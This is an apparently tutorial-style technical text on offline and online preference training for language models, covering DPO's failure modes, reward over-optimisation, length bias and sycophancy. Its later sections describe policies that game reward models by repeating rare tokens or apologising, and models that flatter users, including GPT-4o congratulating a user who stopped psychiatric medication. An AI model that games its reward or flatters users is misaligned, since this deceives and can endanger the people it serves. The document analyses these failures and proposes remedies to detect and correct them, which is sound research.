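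Extrapolation error can only occur when a method estimates the value of unseen responses. Filtering doesn't estimate these values, so a filtered model may never learn A, but a bad estimate won't push it towards an invented response. The Q-learning used to train the MIT chatbots did estimate them, which helps explain the chatbots' odd language. Suppose 1,000 untried tokens are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.2, and an algorithm that takes the maximum will choose that token, with no new trial to correct the mistake.

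A stored dataset can be a poor match for the model being trained even when it contains every good response and every score is right. Suppose the dataset compares each pair of responses A, B and C equally often. Early in training, the model gives C 30% of the time, so comparisons with C are useful. Later, the model hardly ever gives C and the choice between A and B matters most, but two-thirds of the comparisons still involve C.

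### Why exact correction fails

In principle, a team can correct exactly for the difference between two policies. If μ is the policy that wrote the data and π is the policy in training, each stored response gets a weight called the importance ratio:

w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The average of w · r over data from μ equals the expected reward of π, as long as μ assigns nonzero probability to every response that π can produce. Suppose training has changed the policy's probabilities to 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. Each stored B has a weight of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each C has a weight of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The weighted average reward of the ten responses is 0.9, which is the new policy's expected reward.

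Importance weighting works for three short options but not for paragraphs. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the importance ratio is a product too. If the new policy makes each token 5% more probable, for example by raising it from 0.60 to 0.63, the ratio for a 200-token response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300. If it makes each token 5% less probable, the ratio is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1/28,500. Small changes per token can therefore make the weights of two responses differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

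The importance weights average 1 over responses sampled from μ, so a weight of 17,300 can occur at most about once in 17,300 responses. Most batches of 1,000 contain no such response, and their estimates miss its contribution. When one does appear and the other weights are near 1, it carries about 95% of the batch's total weight, so the update depends almost entirely on that response's score. The correction is right on average, but its estimates are too noisy to be useful at any practical batch size.

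PPO avoids multiplying probability ratios across a response by treating each token's ratio separately, so a ratio of 1.05 stays at 1.05 however long the response is. This makes the correction inexact, because it ignores how much more or less likely the policy has become to reach that point in the response. The error is small when the batch comes from a policy a few updates old, as it does in PPO. When a transcript comes from an unrelated bot, many ratios fall outside the clipping range from the start, and clipping them removes most of the correction.

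### How DPO can favour an unseen response

DPO doesn't use importance ratios to correct for where its data came from, and its loss concerns only the two responses in each pair. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small counterexample, from an earlier comparison of DPO and PPO, that shows what can go wrong. The example has three possible responses and a dataset with one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂.

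| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | α | 0 | 1 − α |
| The RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The starting model gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability, so the DPO loss reduces to

−log σ(β · log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)))

For any α above 0, the ratio grows without limit and the loss approaches its minimum of zero as the probability of y₂ approaches zero. With α = 0.01, the policy produces y₃ 99% of the time, although nobody has judged y₃ and the starting model never produces it.

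RLHF prevents this because its KL penalty is infinite for a response that the starting model never gives. Sampling also exposes the problem: if the policy starts to give y₃, that response will soon appear in a batch and receive a score and a penalty. DPO starts from the same penalised objective, but its final loss no longer requires the policy to be the best one for some reward, so its solutions include all the RLHF solutions and others.

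A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the zero in the table is an idealisation, but the same weakness appears with nonzero probabilities. In the running example, where B beats C, moving B from 0.6 to 0.8 and C from 0.3 to 0.1 produced an implied gap of 1.39. A policy that gives B 0.08 and C 0.01 keeps the same 8 to 1 ratio, so it has the same gap and loss. The remaining 0.91 goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones, even though the policy is excellent if it all goes to A and useless if it all goes to nonsense.

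The counterexample shows only what the loss permits. In practice, training starts from a sensible model and normally stops long before a perfect fit, and how the network generalises determines where the probability goes. In a test on HH-RLHF that Zeng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties. This is consistent with the theory, but PPO also had a separate reward model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses.

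### A controlled comparison

A fair test has to give both methods the same preferences. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots side by side.

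1. The researchers trained a judge with 11 billion parameters on the original human preferences.
2. This judge relabelled all the stored pairs. From then on, its choices stood in for the true preferences.
3. In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. In the online arm, a smaller judge, also with 770 million parameters, learned from the same relabelled pairs. An identical policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the smaller judge picked the winner, and the policy trained on the fresh pair.
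5. The large judge compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong opponent, which the researchers had trained online with the large judge itself.

Both arms started from the same SFT model and used the same loss, IPO, which resembles DPO but moves the implied reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. The arms differed only in the source of the responses and in the smaller judge needed to label them.

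In textbook RL, an online learner has an advantage because it sees true rewards and the offline learner does not. Here the online arm's judge was trained on the same pairs as the offline arm, so it gave the online arm no extra information about the large judge's preferences. One might therefore expect the two arms to do equally well.

The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model so that neither method would look better merely because it had been optimised further. This doesn't equalise the resources used, since the online arm also had to generate responses and train a judge. The tuning favoured the offline arm, which ran with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online arm kept one setting.

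In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model, as usually happens with over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies still generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

### What explained the gap

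To find the cause, Tang and colleagues changed the stored pairs and repeated the offline training.

| Pairs in the offline dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Every pair from an online run, in the original order | The same as the online run |
| The same pairs, slightly shuffled | Almost no loss |
| The same pairs, fully shuffled | Little better than the original offline data, except on Chatbot Arena |
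| Two responses from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| One response from an early online policy and one from the final policy | No clear improvement on two from the final policy |
| One response from the starting model and one from an early online policy | Clearly better, and about as good as the original offline data |

The fully shuffled data are the strongest evidence that coverage wasn't the whole problem. They contained the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run in a different order, so coverage was identical, but the gap remained on most datasets. In the online run, the policy trained on each pair when it was likely to give such responses. After shuffling, it trained on some responses long before it could have produced them and on others long after it had stopped producing them. On Chatbot Arena, the shuffled data came much closer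 to the online result, so coverage may have mattered more than order there.

Shuffling the order slightly did little harm, but performance dropped sharply once the researchers shuffled it beyond a certain point. This supports the common practice of updating a policy several times on one batch, as in the InstructGPT training described earlier, provided the data doesn't become too stale.

Higher-quality responses did not make up for being far from the policy being trained. When both responses in a pair came from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, the offline policy remained far worse than that online policy. Standard theory predicts that training should produce a better policy than the one that wrote the data. But it assumes that the earlier policy gives some probability to every possible response, and in practice a highly trained policy produces only a narrow range of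 responses. A likely cause is that the loss compares the two responses with each other. If the starting model would hardly ever write either of two excellent answers, training can make one more probable relative to the other without making either common.

The more successful datasets all contained at least one response that came from the starting model or resembled its own. The original pairs met this condition because the SFT stage had trained the starting model to imitate both responses in every pair. This favours offline training, so the experiment may understate the disadvantage of relabelling transcripts from an unrelated customer-service bot, which would differ more from the starting model's responses.

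The offline policies did learn what their loss trained them to do. Their probabilities correctly predicted the winner of a stored pair 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies' accuracy stayed at or slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy on stored pairs had little correlation with response quality.

The probabilities of the stored winning responses fell in every arm, most of all in the offline one. The offline policies had mainly learned to make the losing responses even less likely than the winning ones, which the DPO counterexample shows can happen. Tang and colleagues note that the decline depends on the dataset and that other researchers have found a milder one.

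The researchers repeated the comparison on three datasets, this time training the model to imitate the winner in each pair and ignore the loser. Online training was still better on two of them, while on Chatbot Arena offline training did about as well or slightly better. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled online data matched the online results, so coverage explained most of the difference. This suggests that, among methods for stored data, pairing is more sensitive to mismatch than filtering is.

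Using larger policies only partly closed the gaps. Scaling policies up about 16-fold, to as many as 11 billion parameters, considerably shrank the gap between online training and shuffled online data on two of three tasks, but the gap between online training and the original offline data shrank more slowly. The researchers did not use state-of-the-art models, and a present-day assistant is much larger and starts from far better training. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap now, and is more useful for separating its causes.

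### How much data each route needs

More recent theory puts a rate on the advantage of fresh responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that, in the worst case, offline learning from comparisons of the starting model's responses needs a number of comparisons proportional to

C / ε²

where C measures coverage, with higher values for worse coverage, and ε is the acceptable error. On-policy DPO needs a number proportional to

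C · log(1/ε)

For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these formulas give a million comparisons offline and about 460 on-policy. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the offline requirement by 100 but only doubles the on-policy one.

The difference arises because coverage improves during on-policy training. The first batch must contain roughly C comparisons for the learner to get useful information about the target. The updated policy is then closer to the target, so its responses are more informative and the next update has a smaller error. An offline learner keeps sampling from the starting model, so its comparisons don't become more informative. If another model wrote the data, that model's coverage replaces C.

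The theorem assumes a simple family of policies that includes the target policy, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a judge whose choices follow the true preferences. The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary RLHF, where the judge is a reward model fitted to a finite set of human comparisons. Using that model to label more fresh responses does not remove its errors. The theorem therefore describes live human feedback better than repeated use of an increasingly outdated reward model.

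Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about stored comparisons by using a weaker criterion. The theorem above concerns recovery of the whole target policy, with the right probability for every response, whereas Kang requires only that the learned reward rank the best response first. With comparisons of the starting model's own responses, the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the number needed to reach a loss of ε grows only with log(1/ε).

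The running example shows why the easier goal needs much less data. In 1,000 pairs of the current model's responses, about 120 compare A with B. People choose A about 73% of the time, so A will almost certainly win most of those 120 judgements. The target policy's probabilities depend on the size of the gap between A and B, which is less certain. Its true value is 1, but a typical sample would give an estimate between about 0.8 and 1.2.

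Kang's result requires that the best response lead the others by a clear margin, that the class of reward models include the true reward, and that the starting model be able to give the best response. The older bot's data fail the last condition. Even when all three conditions hold and the reward model ranks A first, the target policy with β = 1 gives A only 28% of the time, so a developer would have to generate several responses and use the reward model to choose one. The two theorems are compatible because stored comparisons can be enough to identify a good response and still be an inefficient way to train a policy that gives it reliably.

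### The role of a separate preference model

In the DeepMind experiment, the online arm had both fresh responses and a separate judge. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that the judge explains much of the advantage. They compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, in which a separate preference model ranks the policy's new responses and the policy trains on the best and worst of them. Both methods started with the same Anthropic comparisons, which a larger reward model had relabelled.

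A separate preference model outputs a single score for the whole response. DPO expresses the same preference through the probabilities of every token, and this flexibility makes it easier to fit noise. When trained on randomly flipped labels, the DPO version memorised them completely, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance. On real comparisons, the separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

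A result from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* by Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) supports this. They trained a model with only 125 million parameters on human comparisons from HH-RLHF. When trained to output a score, the model predicted the human choice for 63.8% of other pairs, but when trained with DPO it did so for only 50.8%, barely above chance.

Zhang and colleagues used the finding in a new offline method, DP3O, which first trains a separate preference model on the stored pairs, then trains the policy on the same pairs with softer labels. If the preference model gives the winner a 73% chance of winning, the policy's target lies between 73% and the 100% that DPO uses, depending on a setting called α. With α = 0.5, the target is 86.5%, and training stops widening the implied gap between winner and loser at about 1.86, whereas ordinary DPO has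 no such stopping point.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the stored preferred responses | Average | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% | 2.67 |

These results are for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO, and the researchers describe its performance as comparable. That is fair for the comparison with the starting model, where the two methods are less than two points apart, but iterative DPO leads by almost eight points against the stored preferred responses. On the average score, DP3O closes about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO.

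The researchers accept that fresh responses probably explain part of the remaining half. The shuffled data in the DeepMind experiment also suggest this, because a separate judge had labelled all those pairs, yet offline training on them still fell short on most datasets. However, the labels recorded only which response won, not the probabilities that DP3O uses, so these data don't fully test the new explanation.

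Noise in the preference labels reversed the ranking. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O's average win rate was 59.60%, against 54.40% for iterative DPO and 49.13% for DPO. With 45% flipped, DP3O fell to 39.89% and iterative DPO to 11.33%. Iterative DPO started at 19.34% and got worse with each round. Fresh responses make it more efficient to optimize the policy for the judge's preferences, which is harmful if the judge has learned the wrong ones.

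### A weak judge on stored and fresh pairs

Afzali and colleagues trained their small judge to label stored pairs for a much larger policy. People labelled 30% of the pairs, and the judge learned from these and labelled the rest. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the judge's confidence:

2 · (σ(score gap) − 0.5)

A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0 and does not affect training. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. A judge that is often wrong about pairs with similar scores can still be useful, because those pairs have little influence.

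A 13-billion-parameter policy trained with CW-DPO, using the 125-million-parameter judge, scored higher than the SFT model on 61.3% of HH-RLHF prompts, according to an independent reward model. Training on human labels for the same pairs gave 56.9%. An earlier method gave 56.7%, but it both omits the weights and trains its small judge with DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Each figure comes from a single training run, and scores varied by about three to four points between parts of the test set, so CW-DPO's lead over human labels is uncertain.

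When the same kind of judge labelled fresh responses during online training, the results were substantially worse than with online DPO and a dedicated reward model. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving towards text unlike anything in the stored pairs, which were all the small judge had learned from. The smaller judge in the DeepMind experiment also became less accurate during the online run, but it remained accurate enough for online training to give better results.

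Together these experiments suggest that fresh responses have an advantage only if the judge stays reliable on the responses the policy learns to give. Sampling from the current policy then reduces mismatch and improves coverage. When the judge becomes unreliable, stored pairs that resemble its training data can be safer, and confidence weights or soft labels may make better use of them.

### Warning signs and remedies

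A team can check for each fault with a few hundred prompts and occasional samples from the policy.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model's best response to a prompt often beats every stored one | Missing coverage | Add responses from the starting model and score them |
| The policy's responses get higher estimated values than any stored response, but people don't like them | Extrapolation error | Use more cautious estimates or a stronger KL penalty |
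| Both responses in the stored pairs become much less probable | Probability is moving outside the pairs | Add an imitation loss on good chosen responses, or stop earlier |
| Accuracy on stored pairs rises but the policy's own responses don't improve | Mismatch | Replace old pairs with pairs from a recent policy |
| The judge agrees with people less often on fresh pairs | The judge is outside its range | Collect comparisons of recent responses and retrain it |

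To check coverage, the team can sample 16 responses per prompt from the starting model and have people compare the best of them with the best stored response. People need to make the final choice because a scorer that overrates unfamiliar text would also make the stored responses look worse. If the stored responses are good but very improbable under the starting model, the problem is distance, and the DeepMind results suggest replacing at least one response in each pair with one from the starting model. New labels alone won't fix either poor coverage or distance.

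Importance ratios are a poor basis for updates on long responses, but they make a useful alarm. A standard summary is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the policy that gives B 90% of the time and C 10%, the older bot's ten responses have an effective sample size of about 4.9, so half the data is in effect lost. As responses get longer, the effective sample size quickly falls close to 1, and the average log-ratio per token is then easier to track.

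The average weight is another useful check, and it should be close to 1. If the policy gave A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%, the average weight of the ten stored responses would be only 0.5, because the other half of the policy's probability would be on a response that isn't in the store. Calculating the weights requires the probabilities under the policy that produced the data. For old logs or human-written text, the team can estimate these probabilities with a model trained to imitate the stored responses.

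When the probabilities of the chosen responses fall, the policy may be moving to something better or something worse, so the team has to read what it now writes. An imitation loss on the chosen responses can keep their probability up, but Tang and colleagues caution that it does harm when both responses in a pair are poor. A team should therefore apply it only to pairs whose chosen response is good in itself, not just better than the rejected one.

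The team should test the judge on fresh pairs, because its accuracy on held-out stored pairs can stay high while the policy's responses become less like them. At each checkpoint, people can compare a small sample of the current policy's responses without seeing the judge's choices. If their agreement with the judge falls and the team can't collect new comparisons, it should stop online training and return to the last checkpoint where the judge was reliable.

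## Errors in the feedback itself

So far the scores in the three-response example have been right. Now suppose response A is a confident answer built on an invented fact. Hurried raters liked such answers, so the reward model scores A at 2, but its true reward is −1. The true rewards for B and C are still 1 and 0. The current model gives A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%, so its true expected reward is 0.5.

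RLHF with β = 1 makes the same update as before because the scores haven't changed. A's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.28 and the estimated reward from 0.80 to 1.16, while the true expected reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. Filtering the older bot's ten responses at a threshold of 1 still produces a model that always gives B, with a true reward of 1.0. The mistake about A does no harm in this case because none of the ten responses is A.

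A mistake about a stored response has the opposite effect. Suppose the scorer correctly scores A at −1 but scores C at 1.5, perhaps because C opens with a polite apology. A team that keeps only the top-scoring stored responses keeps six copies of C. A model trained on these has a true reward of 0, worse than the older bot's 0.4. RLHF with the same scores and β = 1 reaches a true reward of about 0.53, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that mostly gives B.

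RLHF tries many responses and reinforces those that score well, so it tends to find the ones its scorer overrates. Relabelling can't find new overrated responses, but it repeats the biases of its scorer and its log, and no new human judgements correct them. A team that keeps collecting comparisons during RLHF will soon ask people to judge response A, because the policy now produces it more than a quarter of the time.

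Filtering is also safer here than some other ways of using stored data. If a team trains the model by conditioning on scores and then requests a score of 2, the model extrapolates from responses that scored 2 on other prompts, which may include other invented facts. If the team trains on pairs instead, the training does not determine A's probability.

### Over-optimisation

In the example, RLHF does damage from the start because A is fairly common. More often, the overrated responses are rare, and training improves the model at first and harms it later. The last two columns of this table show a model that starts with A at 1%, B at 66% and C at 33%.

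| β | Estimated reward (A starts at 10%) | True reward (A starts at 10%) | Estimated reward (A starts at 1%) | True reward (A starts at 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | −0.10 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.90 | −0.80 | 1.45 | 0.09 |

With A at 1%, the early gains come from replacing C with B. Once C is nearly gone, the only way to raise the score further is to give more of A. The estimated reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this shift.

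The usual accuracy test does little to reveal this error either. If A is this rare, a reward model that is wrong about every comparison involving A still picks the better response in 96% of pairs of different responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which the reward rises with quality across two common responses but is highest for a poor response that the model gives 2% of the time.

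Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT stand in for people. Its choices served as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of its comparisons, and optimised a policy against each one. They used PPO and also best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

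best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

RL: R = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Changing the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao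 and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true reward. If each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. When the reward and the noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is real, but the true reward still never declines. It declines only if the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error has no effect, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. It also cites an analysis of selecting responses at the time of use, in which true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

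A team can estimate before training whether quality will initially rise or fall. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that under weak optimisation, the average of any measured property of the responses changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward model's score. The team can therefore sample responses from the starting model, have people rate them carefully, and compute the covariance between the ratings and the scores. In the example, the covariance is 0.20 when A starts at 1%, so quality improves at first. When A starts at 10%, the covariance is exactly zero and quality only declines. This test does not predict where quality will peak.

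People have to compare responses from successive checkpoints to find the peak, and the team should keep the best checkpoint rather than the last. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Such checks are still needed with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate set of health questions until about step 240, when it reached 31.2%. By step 600 its rubric score had risen to 72%, but its score on the separate questions had fallen below its step-240 level. A science policy lost 22 points from its peak within the same 600 steps.

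### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the amount of preference data to the safe amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. Choosing a response is then like choosing the largest of many random numbers after seeing some noisy comparisons between them. More draws help, but ever more slowly.

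Once K exceeds log(pM), the comparisons provide no more information for further optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only log 10, or 2.3. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by about 12%.

The researchers tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Nobody knows p for a real assistant, so the rule is most useful for adjusting a KL limit that a team has already measured. If quality peaked at a KL divergence of 6 with 20,000 comparisons, it should peak at about 6.7 with 40,000. The experiments used best-of-n and direct reweighting of the starting policy's responses. Gao and colleagues showed that PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so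 teams need to measure the peak separately for PPO.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO can over-optimise even though it trains on stored comparisons and has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a public set of summarisation comparisons. They used three related losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

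Win rates showed the familiar rise and fall with all three losses, and the RL formula from Gao and colleagues fitted them well. With weak penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO deteriorated least, with little or no decline for the largest model.

DPO's loss only partly constrains the probability of responses outside the labelled pairs, and contradictory labels weaken that constraint further. Suppose one rater prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. If the starting model gives the two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could give each almost none and put nearly all its probability on an unseen y₃. Rater noise can therefore let a policy shift probability away from both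 responses, even though the two judgements appear to cancel out.

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between summary quality and either the training loss or the accuracy on preference pairs, so neither is a good basis for deciding when to stop training. A team using DPO should save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data and have people compare samples from them. If the best checkpoint is an early one, the natural fix is a stronger penalty or IPO.

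### Scores for unfamiliar responses

As an RLHF policy moves away from the responses that people judged, the reward model gives some of its new responses high scores that no rater would have given. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because these trigger quirks left by reward-model training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, so the policy could raise its score by apologising.

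To check whether a reward model is still reliable at high scores, a team can have people compare the highest-scoring 1% of fresh responses with responses that score near the middle. A random sample would mostly contain ordinary responses, on which the reward model is reliable. If people don't prefer the top group, the scores are no longer useful in the range the policy is approaching.

One correction is to train several reward models and penalise responses whose scores vary between them, much as the MIT chatbots used the lowest of five value estimates. This works only for errors that differ between models. If raters consistently liked apologies, every model trained on their choices will score apologies too highly, and the penalty will not correct the error.

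Collecting new human comparisons during training, as Anthropic did weekly, can correct shared errors if the raters judge better than before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the last. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead updates the reward model using the policy's internal activations. These looked different for over-optimised and normal responses, but the published illustration compares only eight of each.

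For stored conversations, the equivalent risk is that the scorer was not trained on text like that in the log. The same check applies, with the advantage that the responses don't change while people read them.

### Bias towards length

Sometimes the reward model predicts people's choices correctly, but the choices are flawed. Raters often choose long answers because they look thorough, without checking whether the extra text helps. The RLHF Book's lecture describes the result as verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

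Models trained by either method pick up this bias. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length alone predicted the reward implied by a DPO policy. Length explained more of the reward for weaker models and under tighter KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones.

A team can detect a bias toward longer responses by measuring how scores correlate with length among several responses to the same prompt. Comparing across prompts would be misleading because some questions need long answers. The team can then have people compare the policy's responses with others of similar length. If the policy's advantage disappears in these comparisons, much of its apparent improvement was due to length.

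Corrections for length bias include subtracting a length penalty from the score and, for DPO, length normalisation, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends. These address only length, and a policy that can't gain from length may exploit another weakness. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the model had higher win rates once length was taken into account, but under tight KL budgets it did worse than the ordinary one. Over-optimisation continued and may have become worse.

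### Bias towards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear. It includes accepting a false premise and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human comparisons, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

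Shapira and colleagues work out how optimisation enlarges such a preference. Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees with a probability of p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. After optimisation, the probability of agreement is

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the feedback scores agreement 1 and correction 0. With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the rate rises to 2.7%. The bias therefore adds little agreement when the model is already confident of the facts.

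A reward model that scores honest corrections above agreement on average can still train a dialogue model to flatter users. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0.5 and one in ten scores 3 because it is warmly written. Agreeing responses then average only 0.75, and training with a strong KL penalty (β = 10) makes agreement slightly less frequent. With β = 1, the few high scores have much more influence. The average of exp(score/β) is then 3.49 for agreeing responses (m₁) and 2.72 for corrections (m₀), so agreement becomes more frequent.

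To measure how often reward models favour agreement over correction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Under best-of-n sampling, agreement became more common as n increased on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model.

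This experiment doubles as a check, since it needs only a reward model and a set of questions with known answers. The team should look at the top of each group's scores as well as the averages. For a correction, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty of

β · log(m₁/m₀)

from agreeing responses whenever this is positive and the user's belief is false. In the last example the penalty is 0.25. It stops optimisation from increasing agreement while changing the resulting policy as little as possible. But it needs a classifier that reliably recognises agreement during training, and the policy may learn to exploit that too, for instance by endorsing a claim through selective framing. The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

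They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will like an answer that repeats it. A separate rater would be less likely to share the misconception. Nobody has tested this yet, but if it is right, it applies to Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who judged replies to their own messages, and even more to users who vote on a chatbot's answers.

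### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication.

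OpenAI trained its models with SFT, then with RL on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, as well as fresher data, memory changes and other modifications. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user votes had probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

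Changing the weights in a mixture of signals can change which answer it favours, even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the vote signal scores it 2 points above. The flattering answer scores higher overall once votes make up more than a third of the total weight. OpenAI did not give the actual weights.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't been explicitly asked to check for sycophancy, and no evaluation used for release decisions measured it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

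By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

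OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes together, not to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes alone. It said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

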